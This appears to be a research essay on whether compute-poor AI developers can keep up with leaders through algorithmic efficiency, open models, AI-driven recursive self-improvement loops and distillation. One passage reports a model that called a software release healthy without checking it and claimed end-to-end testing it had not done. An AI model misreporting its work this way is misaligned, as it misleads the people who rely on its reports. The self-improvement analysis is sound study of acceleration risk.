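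A rate measured from an old baseline therefore partly reflects how fast labs bought chips. A developer that can't buy more chips gets the transformer's benefit once, at its own scale, and that benefit doesn't grow afterwards. Steven Byrnes draws the same conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, calling the threefold rate mostly an artefact of the method behind it.

Reference dependence also helps explain why the headline rates look implausible. Nearly six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3. At tenfold a year, that would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency, yet Epoch AI notes that the two models' algorithms aren't very different.

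The most useful baseline for a small developer today is the transformer it already has. Gundlach's team removed four improvements made since 2017 from a modern transformer, all at once. The older version needed only 1.33 times as much compute, and its scaling exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version. Because the two exponents are close, the improvements helped large and small trainers about equally, but they didn't help either very much. They give little reason to expect that a steady supply of similar changes will make up for having a hundredth as many chips.

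### How far this evidence reaches

The experiments behind these figures were tiny, with final runs that took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip already several generations old. Estimates for the scale of 2023 extrapolate the LSTM curve about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and Epoch AI points out that the dependence on scale might itself change at larger scales.

The total is also sensitive to the exponents. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25 per cent larger or smaller, with the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the gain at 2023 budgets could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If that result can vary too, the range is 17-fold to over two million-fold. In each case, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress, so the paper's qualitative claim is much more robust than the figure of 3,360. A better-tuned LSTM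 could weaken both, and one may be possible, because researchers have published little about how to scale LSTMs and Gundlach's team could not try every combination of settings.

The paper barely covers some of the most important recent work. It took its figures for data and tokenisers (the programs that split text into pieces) from other studies and left them out of the main total, which stops in 2023. It doesn't cover post-training or reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One estimate is that the move to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold gain in pretraining compute, but it requires much more inference compute. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argued that training compute used to be a good measure of the resources a capability required, but no longer is because of reasoning models. A small developer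 could save on training and still find the resulting model expensive to use.

Forethought's 2026 notes add some evidence on these omissions, but the rates they calculate are out of date. They use the first version of the Gundlach paper, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the compute frontier and 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The revision lowered the frontier figure to 3,360-fold. The notes' other evidence doesn't depend on those figures. The rates that Cunningham and colleagues quote from the Gundlach paper, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, also match its first version.

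Gundlach's team treated mixture of experts, for example, as a constant twofold efficiency gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain keeps rising with compute. The estimated gain is sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one study and twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates disagree about the size of the effect, because a gain that rises with compute should be larger at 10²² FLOP. If both studies are right that the gain rises, one of the main improvements of recent years has also helped larger trainers more.

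Forethought expects the same of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A model that almost never succeeds therefore learns little, and small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, and Forethought calls the question deeply uncertain. An experiment to measure it would be hard to design, because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training and its main benefit is probably on tasks unlike those in the training set.

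### Better data

Better data is the efficiency gain most likely to help small developers as much as large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate its effect from that of better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

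At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient and the newer recipes 3.7 times. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two. The oldest dataset contained about nine billion tokens (pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest draws on crawls of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would help a model most.

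A university group can download these collections as easily as OpenAI can, and may even benefit more from them. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost any text and mainly needs more of it. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower quality. Forethought cites a study concluding that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, data filtering would be a rare example of an improvement whose value falls as compute grows.

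The 3.7-fold gain from model design may still have been important. Patel and Han think much of the design work made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and making them fit into memory. Their small experiments could hardly detect that benefit, which goes almost entirely to developers with large clusters. The benchmarks also favour certain kinds of text. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older Reddit-based collection, probably because the tests covered little of what it contains.

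Public web text is also only part of the data that leading labs use. They spend billions of dollars on data, including work by human experts and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Patel and Han tested none of this. A private dataset costs about the same to make whether the buyer trains a small model or a huge one, so the expense is easier to justify for a lab that can spread it over more compute, as with the fixed research cost in the earlier example of the rich lab and the poor developer.

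### The falling cost of an old model

The clearest case of an efficiency gain reaching small developers is the cost of matching GPT-2, which has fallen about 600-fold since 2019. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, while Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it after three hours on eight H100s, according to a note by Karpathy reproduced in Willison (2026).

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by one of the Gundlach paper's authors, estimates how much of this came from algorithms. It uses the records of the speed contest that produced the Muon optimiser. The contest keeps the model's size, the data and the target loss the same, so nearly all the improvement comes from better methods. The essay estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, with slightly larger gains in smaller models. The contest's founder expects some of the tricks not to work in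 larger models. A rough allowance for better data raises the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, although part of that increase comes from using data more sensibly rather than from better data.

| Evidence at small scale | Better data included? | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 2012–2023 | No | 1.3 |
| Contest models the size of GPT-2, 2019–2026 | No | 1.6 |
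| The same, with a rough allowance for data | Yes | 2.2 |
| Public recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | Yes | 1.57 |

All four rates are well below the usual estimates of threefold to tenfold a year, and none of them covers post-training. A developer with a fixed budget would need almost five years of progress at 1.6-fold a year, or almost three at 2.2-fold, to get what a cluster ten times the size would have given it at the start. Small developers can do more with their chips every year, but GPT-2 is a fixed target, and hardly anyone would now pay for a model that performs like it.

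### How soon frontier performance reaches a desktop computer

Small developers can also benefit from models that others have trained. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, released in July 2025, scored 53 on a general index of intelligence, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, which was among the best models in the world in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that the lag in practical use might be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

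Newer figures cover open models of any size, most of which need more than one GPU. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, a capability gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Public benchmarks probably overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), presented at a conference, forecast that a model running on one gaming card would match GLM 5.2, a large open model from Zhipu, in roughly 18 months. That is one practitioner's guess, but it implies that desktop models trail the best open models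 by more than a year.

These lags measure how soon people can *run* a capable model, which takes far less compute than training one. The strongest models in Epoch AI's consumer-hardware comparison came from Alibaba, LG and OpenAI, which weren't limited to consumer hardware for training. A university group can therefore study and adapt a model perhaps a year behind the best without having made any of the improvements that produced it. If the larger companies stopped releasing their weights, the group would have to rely on its own training runs, where progress has been much slower.

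## Can a self-improvement loop run on a small budget?

Small developers gain only slowly from better algorithms when people do the research. Under the scarcity argument's fourth premise, they could gain faster because AI takes over the research and each improved model finds the next improvement sooner. Whether gains compound this way depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before. A small budget weakens some of those responses but not others.

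### Three responses multiplied together

In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms make an AI more capable for the same training compute, a more capable AI gets more research done, and the extra research produces better algorithms.

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *Ȧ* its rate of improvement. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in *A* raises capability by *c* per cent, a 1 per cent rise in capability raises research effort by *u* per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in research effort raises *Ȧ* by λ per cent. Through the loop, a 1 per cent rise in *A* then raises *Ȧ* by λ*uc* per cent. It also has a direct effect of φ per cent, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Progress keeps speeding up without outside help if φ + λ*uc* is greater than 1. As long as φ is below 1, that is the same as

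λ/(1 − φ) × *u* × *c* > 1.

The first factor is the return to research. When growth is steady, this return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so economists can estimate it without knowing λ or φ. The other two factors are the research response (*u*) and the capability response (*c*).

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It treats each extra point as the same proportional gain in capability.

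| | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year |
| Capability response | 6.5 | ECI points gained when training compute grows 2.7-fold |
| Research response needed | 15% per point | 1 ÷ 6.5 |
| Research response so far | 9% per point | Fourfold productivity over 16 points |
| Product at present | 0.59 | 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 |

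The 9 per cent comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a more recent model, and spreading that gain over 16 points gives about 9 per cent a point. (Without rounding, the product is 0.56.) On these figures the loop does not sustain itself, though according to the paper it appears to be strengthening.

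The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would lower the product to 0.28. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may help research much more than earlier ones did. If the rise from twofold to fourfold had come entirely in the last four points, the recent response would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold.

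The estimate of the return to research is also shaky. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort there may have more than tripled in a year. Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

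A loop below the threshold still amplifies growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. With steady growth and a product of 0.59, efficiency eventually grows as if those inputs were growing 1/(1 − 0.59), or 2.4, times as fast. The paper doesn't apply this to rivals of different sizes, but the implication is bad for small ones. Suppose one developer doubles its research inputs every year and another increases them by 50%. The efficiency gap between them would widen by a third each year without the loop and double each year with it, even before counting the first developer's larger training runs.

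### The same loop with less compute

Cunningham and colleagues don't compare large and small developers, but their equations apply to both. Each response in the equations is a ratio of proportional changes. If these ratios are the same at every scale, their product is the same for a well-funded lab and for one with a tenth or a hundredth of its compute, and the smaller lab's loop sustains itself under the same conditions.

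Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result by a different route. Burtsev's measure is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives development and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds. The formula doesn't include the amount of research a developer does per year, so in this simplest version of the model, more compute speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether small improvements lead to larger ones.

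That is the best theoretical support for the fourth premise, but speed matters greatly in a race. Suppose *R* is 1.2 and an improvement takes half a year to lead to better research. If research moves fast enough for ideas to become harder at a rate of 1 a year, Burtsev's formula implies that the effect of a small improvement doubles about every five and a half years. For a developer whose research moves at a tenth of that speed, doubling takes about 37 years. That developer's loop still amplifies improvements, but far too slowly to be worth building.

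Burtsev adds that compute does change the loop itself if it preserves more gains, makes AI more useful in research or shortens the development cycle. All three effects seem likely in practice, and the calibration gives some idea of how much they matter.

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so the slope of 6.5 should be about the same for a small developer, but from a lower starting point. With identical algorithms, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would score about 15 ECI points lower, and one trained with a hundredth about 30 lower. Fifteen points is nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. A developer with a tenth of the compute would therefore be doing research with AI roughly as capable as the models of early 2025, whose effect on engineers' productivity, if any, was too small to measure reliably.

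This lowers the research response as well. Cunningham and colleagues think the response grows with capability, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A small developer can have the same equation as a large one but be at a point on the curve where an extra ECI point does little for research.

The slope could also be lower if new algorithms need scale. The paper's appendix gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. If the rich lab has *T* = 100, the small lab has *T* = 10, and both start with *A* = 10, their capabilities are 1,000 and 100. If AI researchers then raise *A* to 100 at both labs, the rich lab's capability rises to 10,000, but the small lab's stays at 100 because it has too little compute to use the new methods.

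The same appendix describes a more hopeful possibility for small developers. Past algorithms may have favoured large scales because labs expected to keep growing and had no reason to look for alternatives. An AI told to improve itself on fixed compute might find methods that keep getting more out of small runs, as academic groups already try to do. The paper calls this directed technical change, Acemoglu's term. This is a possibility, not a finding, so a small developer would be betting that such methods exist and that rich labs have overlooked them.

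A small developer can rent plenty of AI labour and still have very few chips for experiments. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, making the AI more capable then adds little. In the production function from the discussion of labour and compute, with equal weights and ρ at −0.4, 1 per cent more labour raises research effort by 0.5 per cent at a rich lab with balanced inputs, but by 0.28 per cent at a developer with the same labour and a tenth of the experimental compute. If the rich lab's loop has a product of 0.59, this difference alone reduces the small developer's to about 0.34.

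**Inference compute.** Fewer chips also mean fewer copies of the AI running. The paper suggests estimating the research response as γ*S*, where *S* is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and γ compares the value of better AI with that of more AI. Older data put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the response reaches the threshold only when half of all research spending goes to running AI, and at 0.15 even the whole budget is barely enough. Since *S* is a share, a small developer can match a rich lab's, but only by giving up experiments it could already barely fund.

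A small budget is less of a handicap when the returns to extra spending diminish quickly. METR measured how much AI agents gained from spending more on the GPT-2 speed contest. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars a run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed and kept finding improvements for longer. A university group can afford a few thousand dollars, and a rich lab gets little more from the agents by spending a hundred times as much on the same task. But if returns diminish this fast on other tasks too, the self-improvement loop is weak at any budget.

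For very small models, the GPT-2 contest suggests progress of about 1.6-fold a year without better data, instead of the calibration's threefold. If the research effort behind small models also tripled each year, the return to research would be 0.43 instead of 1, and the research response would have to reach 36 per cent a point. Nobody has measured that effort, and if it grew more slowly, the return was higher. A small developer also learns some things from other people's research, which its own loop doesn't produce.

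### Growth spurts and training time

AI probably helps most with the parts of training where results are quick and cheap to check. Cunningham and colleagues show how this unevenness can cause a temporary spurt in efficiency. Suppose a training run has two equally expensive parts and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if that part becomes free, efficiency can only double until somebody improves the other part. Some tasks also have a natural limit. Low-level code that already reaches half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

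Small developers are especially likely to get spurts of this kind. They have enough compute to test faster code or cheaper ways of running a model, but a new model design may need testing at large scale. A loop limited to improvements that can be tested with little compute will run out of them and stop.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that AI able to do all AI research would plausibly accelerate progress even on fixed hardware, since software seemed to be improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. Spending months training each successor would slow the process, but better algorithms could also shorten the training runs.

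Having few chips makes a self-improvement loop harder to run. If a frontier training run takes three months, a lab with a hundredth of the chips would need 25 years for the same run, so it has to train a much smaller model. It can use each efficiency gain to make the next run faster or the next model better, but not both. A well-funded lab faces the same choice, but starts with far more chips.

### Revenue as part of the loop

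The loop described so far runs only through research. Cunningham and colleagues add a second route, in which more capable AI brings in more money, which buys more compute and data. Their model covers both whole economies and single firms, and they say this is clearly already happening for firms.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration then has extra terms. Considering only the money that goes into training compute, the firm needs

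0.59 + 6.5*y* > 1,

where *y* is the proportional rise in its budget for each ECI point. That puts the threshold at about 6 per cent a point. The paper doesn't make this calculation, and the result inherits all the uncertainty in the 0.59, but it shows how revenue could carry a firm past a threshold that research alone doesn't reach. The paper expects these economic loops to be slower, partly because chips and data centres take time to build.

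Companies that already sell a lot of AI have the most to gain from this. A university earns nothing from a better model unless a funder notices it. Zhipu, which sells AI, grew its revenue fivefold in a year to 954 million yuan (about $136 million) in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure in less than three days over the same months. But investors pay for much of what AI companies spend, so a start-up with one impressive result could raise enough to speed up its loop.

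### Renting the researcher

A small developer can use another company's model for its research. By late August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using roughly $600 worth of coding agents a day, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). A firm with 100 researchers could match that for about $15 million over 250 working days, around a tenth of MiniMax's R&D compute bill in 2025. A university group of ten would need $1.5 million, which is a lot for a university but much less than the cost of training a comparable model.

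The developer's discoveries improve its own product but not the rented model that does the research, so the loop doesn't close. In the equation, efficiency no longer affects the researcher's capability, so the product of the three responses is zero, and progress can sustain its own acceleration only if φ is above 1. Estimates of φ from past progress in AI and other fields are below 1. The developer's research still speeds up whenever the vendor releases a better model, and so does the research of the vendor and its other customers.

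If the developer uses its own model for the research, the discoveries can improve that model, but the loop starts with a model that is much weaker at research. Using an open-weight model is a compromise.

| Who does the research | Strength at the start | What feeds back into the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| A rented frontier model | Near the frontier | Nothing, unless the vendor adopts the discovery |
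| An open-weight model that the developer keeps training | Months behind the frontier | Better post-training and tools |
| The developer's own model, at a tenth of frontier compute | About 15 ECI points behind, with equal algorithms | Everything it can afford to train with |

An open-weight model is a good starting point because somebody else has already paid for pretraining. But a discovery about pretraining can improve the AI doing the research only after the developer trains a new model from scratch. A developer that can't afford that run can't complete the self-improvement loop for such discoveries.

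The loop can also run through several organisations. Burtsev shows that sharing can produce amplification even when no single developer's loop would. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and improvements at each also contribute 0.4 to the other. The combined figure is 1.1, so gains grow as the developers exchange them. A group of small developers that publish their methods and weights might build a loop this way. A renter could also close its own loop by publishing a method that the vendor then uses in its next model.

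Sharing discoveries makes collective self-improvement more plausible than a single small lab's loop, but it weakens each member's incentive to pay for them. The developer that pays for a discovery shares the benefit with everyone in the network, including a vendor with far more chips to use it on.

### Limits on access

Renting a model works only while the vendor allows it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The company also made the new model less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier LLMs, without telling the user, through methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

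Researchers objected strongly, especially to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what the user asked or say that it wouldn't. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Willison recorded, and announced that flagged requests would instead go visibly to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, revised on 11 June, describes the new arrangement and gives the same reason for having a restriction, that Claude might speed up other developers whose AI poses similar risks and who may lack adequate safeguards.

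The restriction still exists, though it now sounds narrower. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page covering Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, lists distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. The list no longer includes pretraining pipelines, which the system card gave as an example, but it is not exhaustive. Requests covered by the restriction now go to Opus 5.

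Most efficiency research probably falls outside these categories, and Opus 5 is still a capable assistant, so a small developer loses some quality but not all access. But the developer would have to do the restricted tasks to get from small experiments to a large training run. The rule on non-standard chips could also affect developers who can't buy Nvidia chips, depending on which chips Anthropic means.

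Governments can also cut off access. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive. Fable 5 has since returned, but a similar suspension could abruptly halt a research programme that depends on one rented model.

In a thread that Willison quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that Anthropic had the policy backwards. He wrote that a lab worried about recursive self-improvement should stop using the top model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it, so that others could catch up without moving the frontier. Howard himself opposes slowing self-improvement down and would rather open it to everyone. Anthropic's concern about developers with weaker safeguards is a reason not to give everyone that access, but Howard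 is right about the policy's effect on competition. The vendor can use its best model to build the next one, while a customer who tries to do the same gets a weaker model for some of the work.

Such limits give small developers a reason to want a researcher of their own, even a worse one, but the limits don't make a closed loop any cheaper or stronger.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, calls the present process "lossy self-improvement". According to Whitfill and Cunningham, he reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. By "lossy" he means that part of each gain is lost between one model and the next, so AI can be very useful in research without setting off a runaway process.

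There is good evidence of such losses even at a well-funded lab. In June 2026 Anthropic documented a model that reported a software release as healthy without checking it properly, and reported end-to-end testing that it hadn't done. The time people spend finding and correcting these mistakes reduces the gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, still rates the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

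A lossy loop can still amplify improvements. In Burtsev's formula, χ is the fraction of each gain that survives. His illustrative scenarios start with σ at 2 and χ at 0.5, so half of every gain is lost. If *a* is 3, *R* is 0.75 and improvements fade, but if *a* is 6, *R* is 1.5 and they grow despite the losses. Burtsev chose these values to show different outcomes, and nobody has measured the real ones. Losses should also shrink as AI gets better at checking its own work. However, Burtsev finds that amplification within one research paradigm eventually ends because progress becomes too hard, so Lambert could be wrong about the next few years but right about the longer run.

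Small developers may well lose more of each gain. They have fewer people to check the AI's work, and fewer chips for the medium-sized runs that show whether a method works beyond a toy model. A small team can sometimes adopt a good idea faster because fewer people have to approve it, which would partly make up for this. Even a modest difference can matter. If *a*/σ is 2, a lab that keeps 60 per cent of its gains has an *R* of 1.2, while one that keeps 40 per cent has an *R* of 0.8. With the same AI doing the same research, successive improvements would then grow at the first lab and shrink at the second.

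## Copying and distillation as cheaper routes

A small developer that can't afford a self-improvement loop, or doubts that one would work, may still be able to copy the leaders. This is a problem for the scarcity argument, whose fifth premise is that no cheaper route gives the developer as much. For the argument to hold, the loop has to be a better use of scarce money than either imitation or scaling.

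In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways for a compute-poor lab to get more out of its chips. The lab could invent better methods faster than the leaders do, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Only invention can take it past the frontier, though copying can bring it closer. Epoch AI asks whether each approach helps compute-poor labs much more than compute-rich ones, since an equal gain for everyone would leave the gap unchanged.

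### Inventing and replicating

Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute innovate faster. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern LLMs, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is some evidence against the view that scarcity is the main source of new ideas, though the ideas may not have needed so much compute (the transformer's inventors used eight chips). Rich labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power.

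A lab that replicates a method avoids paying for many of the failed ideas that came before it. Researchers learn about rivals' methods from gossip, new colleagues and whatever the rivals publish. Just learning that something is possible can lead other labs to put a lot of effort into it.

Replication can be quick. A small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or training tricks. DeepMind published those details in July 2021, on the same day that the team published its own program, RoseTTAFold. In a standard test of how well predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2. The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 V100 GPUs, using about half as much compute as DeepMind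 by Epoch AI's estimate.

Reasoning models spread in much the same way. Several labs had their own within months of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and some used several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much. But well-funded labs copy too. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

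A lab that understands a new method still has to train a model with it. If the training run takes three months and effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier example, the leader's effective compute roughly doubles during the run. Researchers also move in both directions between poor and rich labs, and a rich lab can study a poor lab's papers and open models. Epoch AI therefore thinks replication doesn't favor poor labs enough to make up for a tenfold gap. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend large sums on experiments, which fits that view.

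### Training on the leaders' output

Distillation favours small developers more clearly, because somebody else has already paid for the teacher model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a simple distillation project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples.

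How much of the teacher's ability a student model acquires depends on its size. DeepSeek trained several Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples of R1's output (about 4 billion tokens), and Epoch AI compared the trained models' scores with R1's.

| | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (mixed maths problems) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37bn | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
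| Student | 32bn | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14bn | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7bn | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5bn | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student keeps most of R1's ability, but it has nearly as many active parameters (those the model uses for each token) as R1. The smallest does well only on MATH, and its GPQA score isn't far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Alibaba had already paid to pretrain all four students, and a developer starting from nothing would have to pay for that too.

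Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. This gap suggests that the saving depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI looked for evidence across a wider range of abilities and found little. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though OpenAI's mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of knowledge.

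*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison for very small models. The researchers distilled a family of models from Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, using between a tenth and a half of the compute that other developers had used for models of similar size and performance. But training the teacher had taken more than ten times as much compute as training all the students combined. The researchers also had the teacher's weights, so they could train the students on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. A developer that rents a closed model usually sees only the text it generates.

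Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. It thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, these would cost $1 million, less than 1 per cent of MiniMax's R&D compute bill in the year to September 2025. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute that a developer can pay for as it goes, without committing to a large cluster. This is especially useful to a lab that has money but can't buy chips.

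However, the data is hard to use well. Lambert notes that a particular teacher's output can unexpectedly make the student worse. Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the compute. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation mainly gives a model its first grasp of a new skill and matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning afterwards. If so, Epoch AI's "several times" may overstate what the next generation of small developers can save.

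### The accusation against six Chinese firms

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training left out the cost of distilled data.

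None of the six firms responded to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, after similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, a company employee pointed out that Anthropic's Fable 5 had gone public only 15 days before K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, but this doesn't rule out distillation from older models.

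The evidence that distillation is widespread is stronger than the evidence that it explains the firms' success. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese labs. In September, the company reported nearly 200 million across five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). These counts come from an injured party, and they measure how much data the firms collected, not how much their models improved. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges reported in February, which Lambert considers negligible for a lab of its size.

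An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second account fits the technical evidence better, because a lab that distils still needs a good pretrained model and its own reinforcement learning. Distillation still makes the Chinese firms weaker examples of scarcity leading to invention, since some of their efficiency comes from compute that American labs paid for.

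### Followers and would-be leaders

A developer that follows others reaches the same capabilities later. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each new era. But Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Distilled and open models may also do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

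Many developers, such as universities and firms that sell cheap models, can accept a delay of this length. Suppose such a developer has a tenth of the compute that a leader used, wants only to match the leader's present model, and can count on training becoming three times as efficient every year. It has to wait about 2.1 years, or 1.1 years if distillation cuts the compute it needs threefold. A self-improvement loop that fitted a year's progress into six months would save the developer about a year without distillation, but only six and a half months with it. Distillation would therefore nearly halve the loop's value to the developer, while the loop would cost just as much to build.

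The leader can't do the same, because it has nobody ahead of it to copy. Being copied does weaken its incentive to pursue self-improvement, since rivals get part of the benefit of research it paid for. But to build a better model than anyone has, it still has to invent something or buy more chips. So developers with little compute that only want to keep up can have a weaker incentive to attempt self-improvement than a well-funded lab has.

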